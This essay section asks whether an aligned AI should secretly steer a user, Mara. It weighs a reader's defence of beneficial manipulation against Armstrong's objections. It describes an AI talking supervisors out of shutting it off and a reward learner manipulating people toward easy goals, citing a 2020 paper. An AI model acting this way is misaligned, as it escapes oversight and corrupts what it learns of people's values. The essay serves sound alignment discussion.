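### Should an aligned AI steer people?

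Some people think the steering that designers are trying to prevent is good. The reader of Armstrong's post who wanted the AI to choose Petrov's breakfast argues that manipulation is bad when someone uses it to harm you but good when it helps you make better decisions. The reader credits bans on lead with halving crime, points out that we pay therapists, fitness instructors and teachers to change us for the better, and asks why an AI shouldn't do the same.

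These examples support open influence better than they support secret steering by a planner that Mara has never heard of. A client knows she has hired a fitness instructor and can dismiss him. Governments banned lead through public laws, and those laws protected people's brains from a poison without making any particular person's decisions for her.

Armstrong values some freedom from manipulation in any case, but also gave practical reasons for it. One is that some safety proposals depend on it, including corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI that talks its supervisors out of switching it off has escaped their control just as much as one that disables the switch.

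His other reason is that manipulation interferes with learning what people value. He cites *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which he wrote with Leike and others. If a system learns its goal from people while it is acting, it may be able to influence what it learns. It can then score well by pushing people towards a goal that is easy to achieve. The paper shows that such a system may even choose a course of action that is certainly worse under every goal it might have, just to push its learning in a convenient direction.

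Designers can't start with a planner that already has an accurate model of what is good for Mara, though a defender of steering could assume one to avoid this problem. They have to build one that learns from what she says and does, and once it steers her, her words and actions are partly a result of the steering. If she applies for more jobs after a month of schedule B, it is hard to tell whether she was already ambitious or the planner made her so. Leaving some of her weeks unsteered, or asking her, could provide more evidence.
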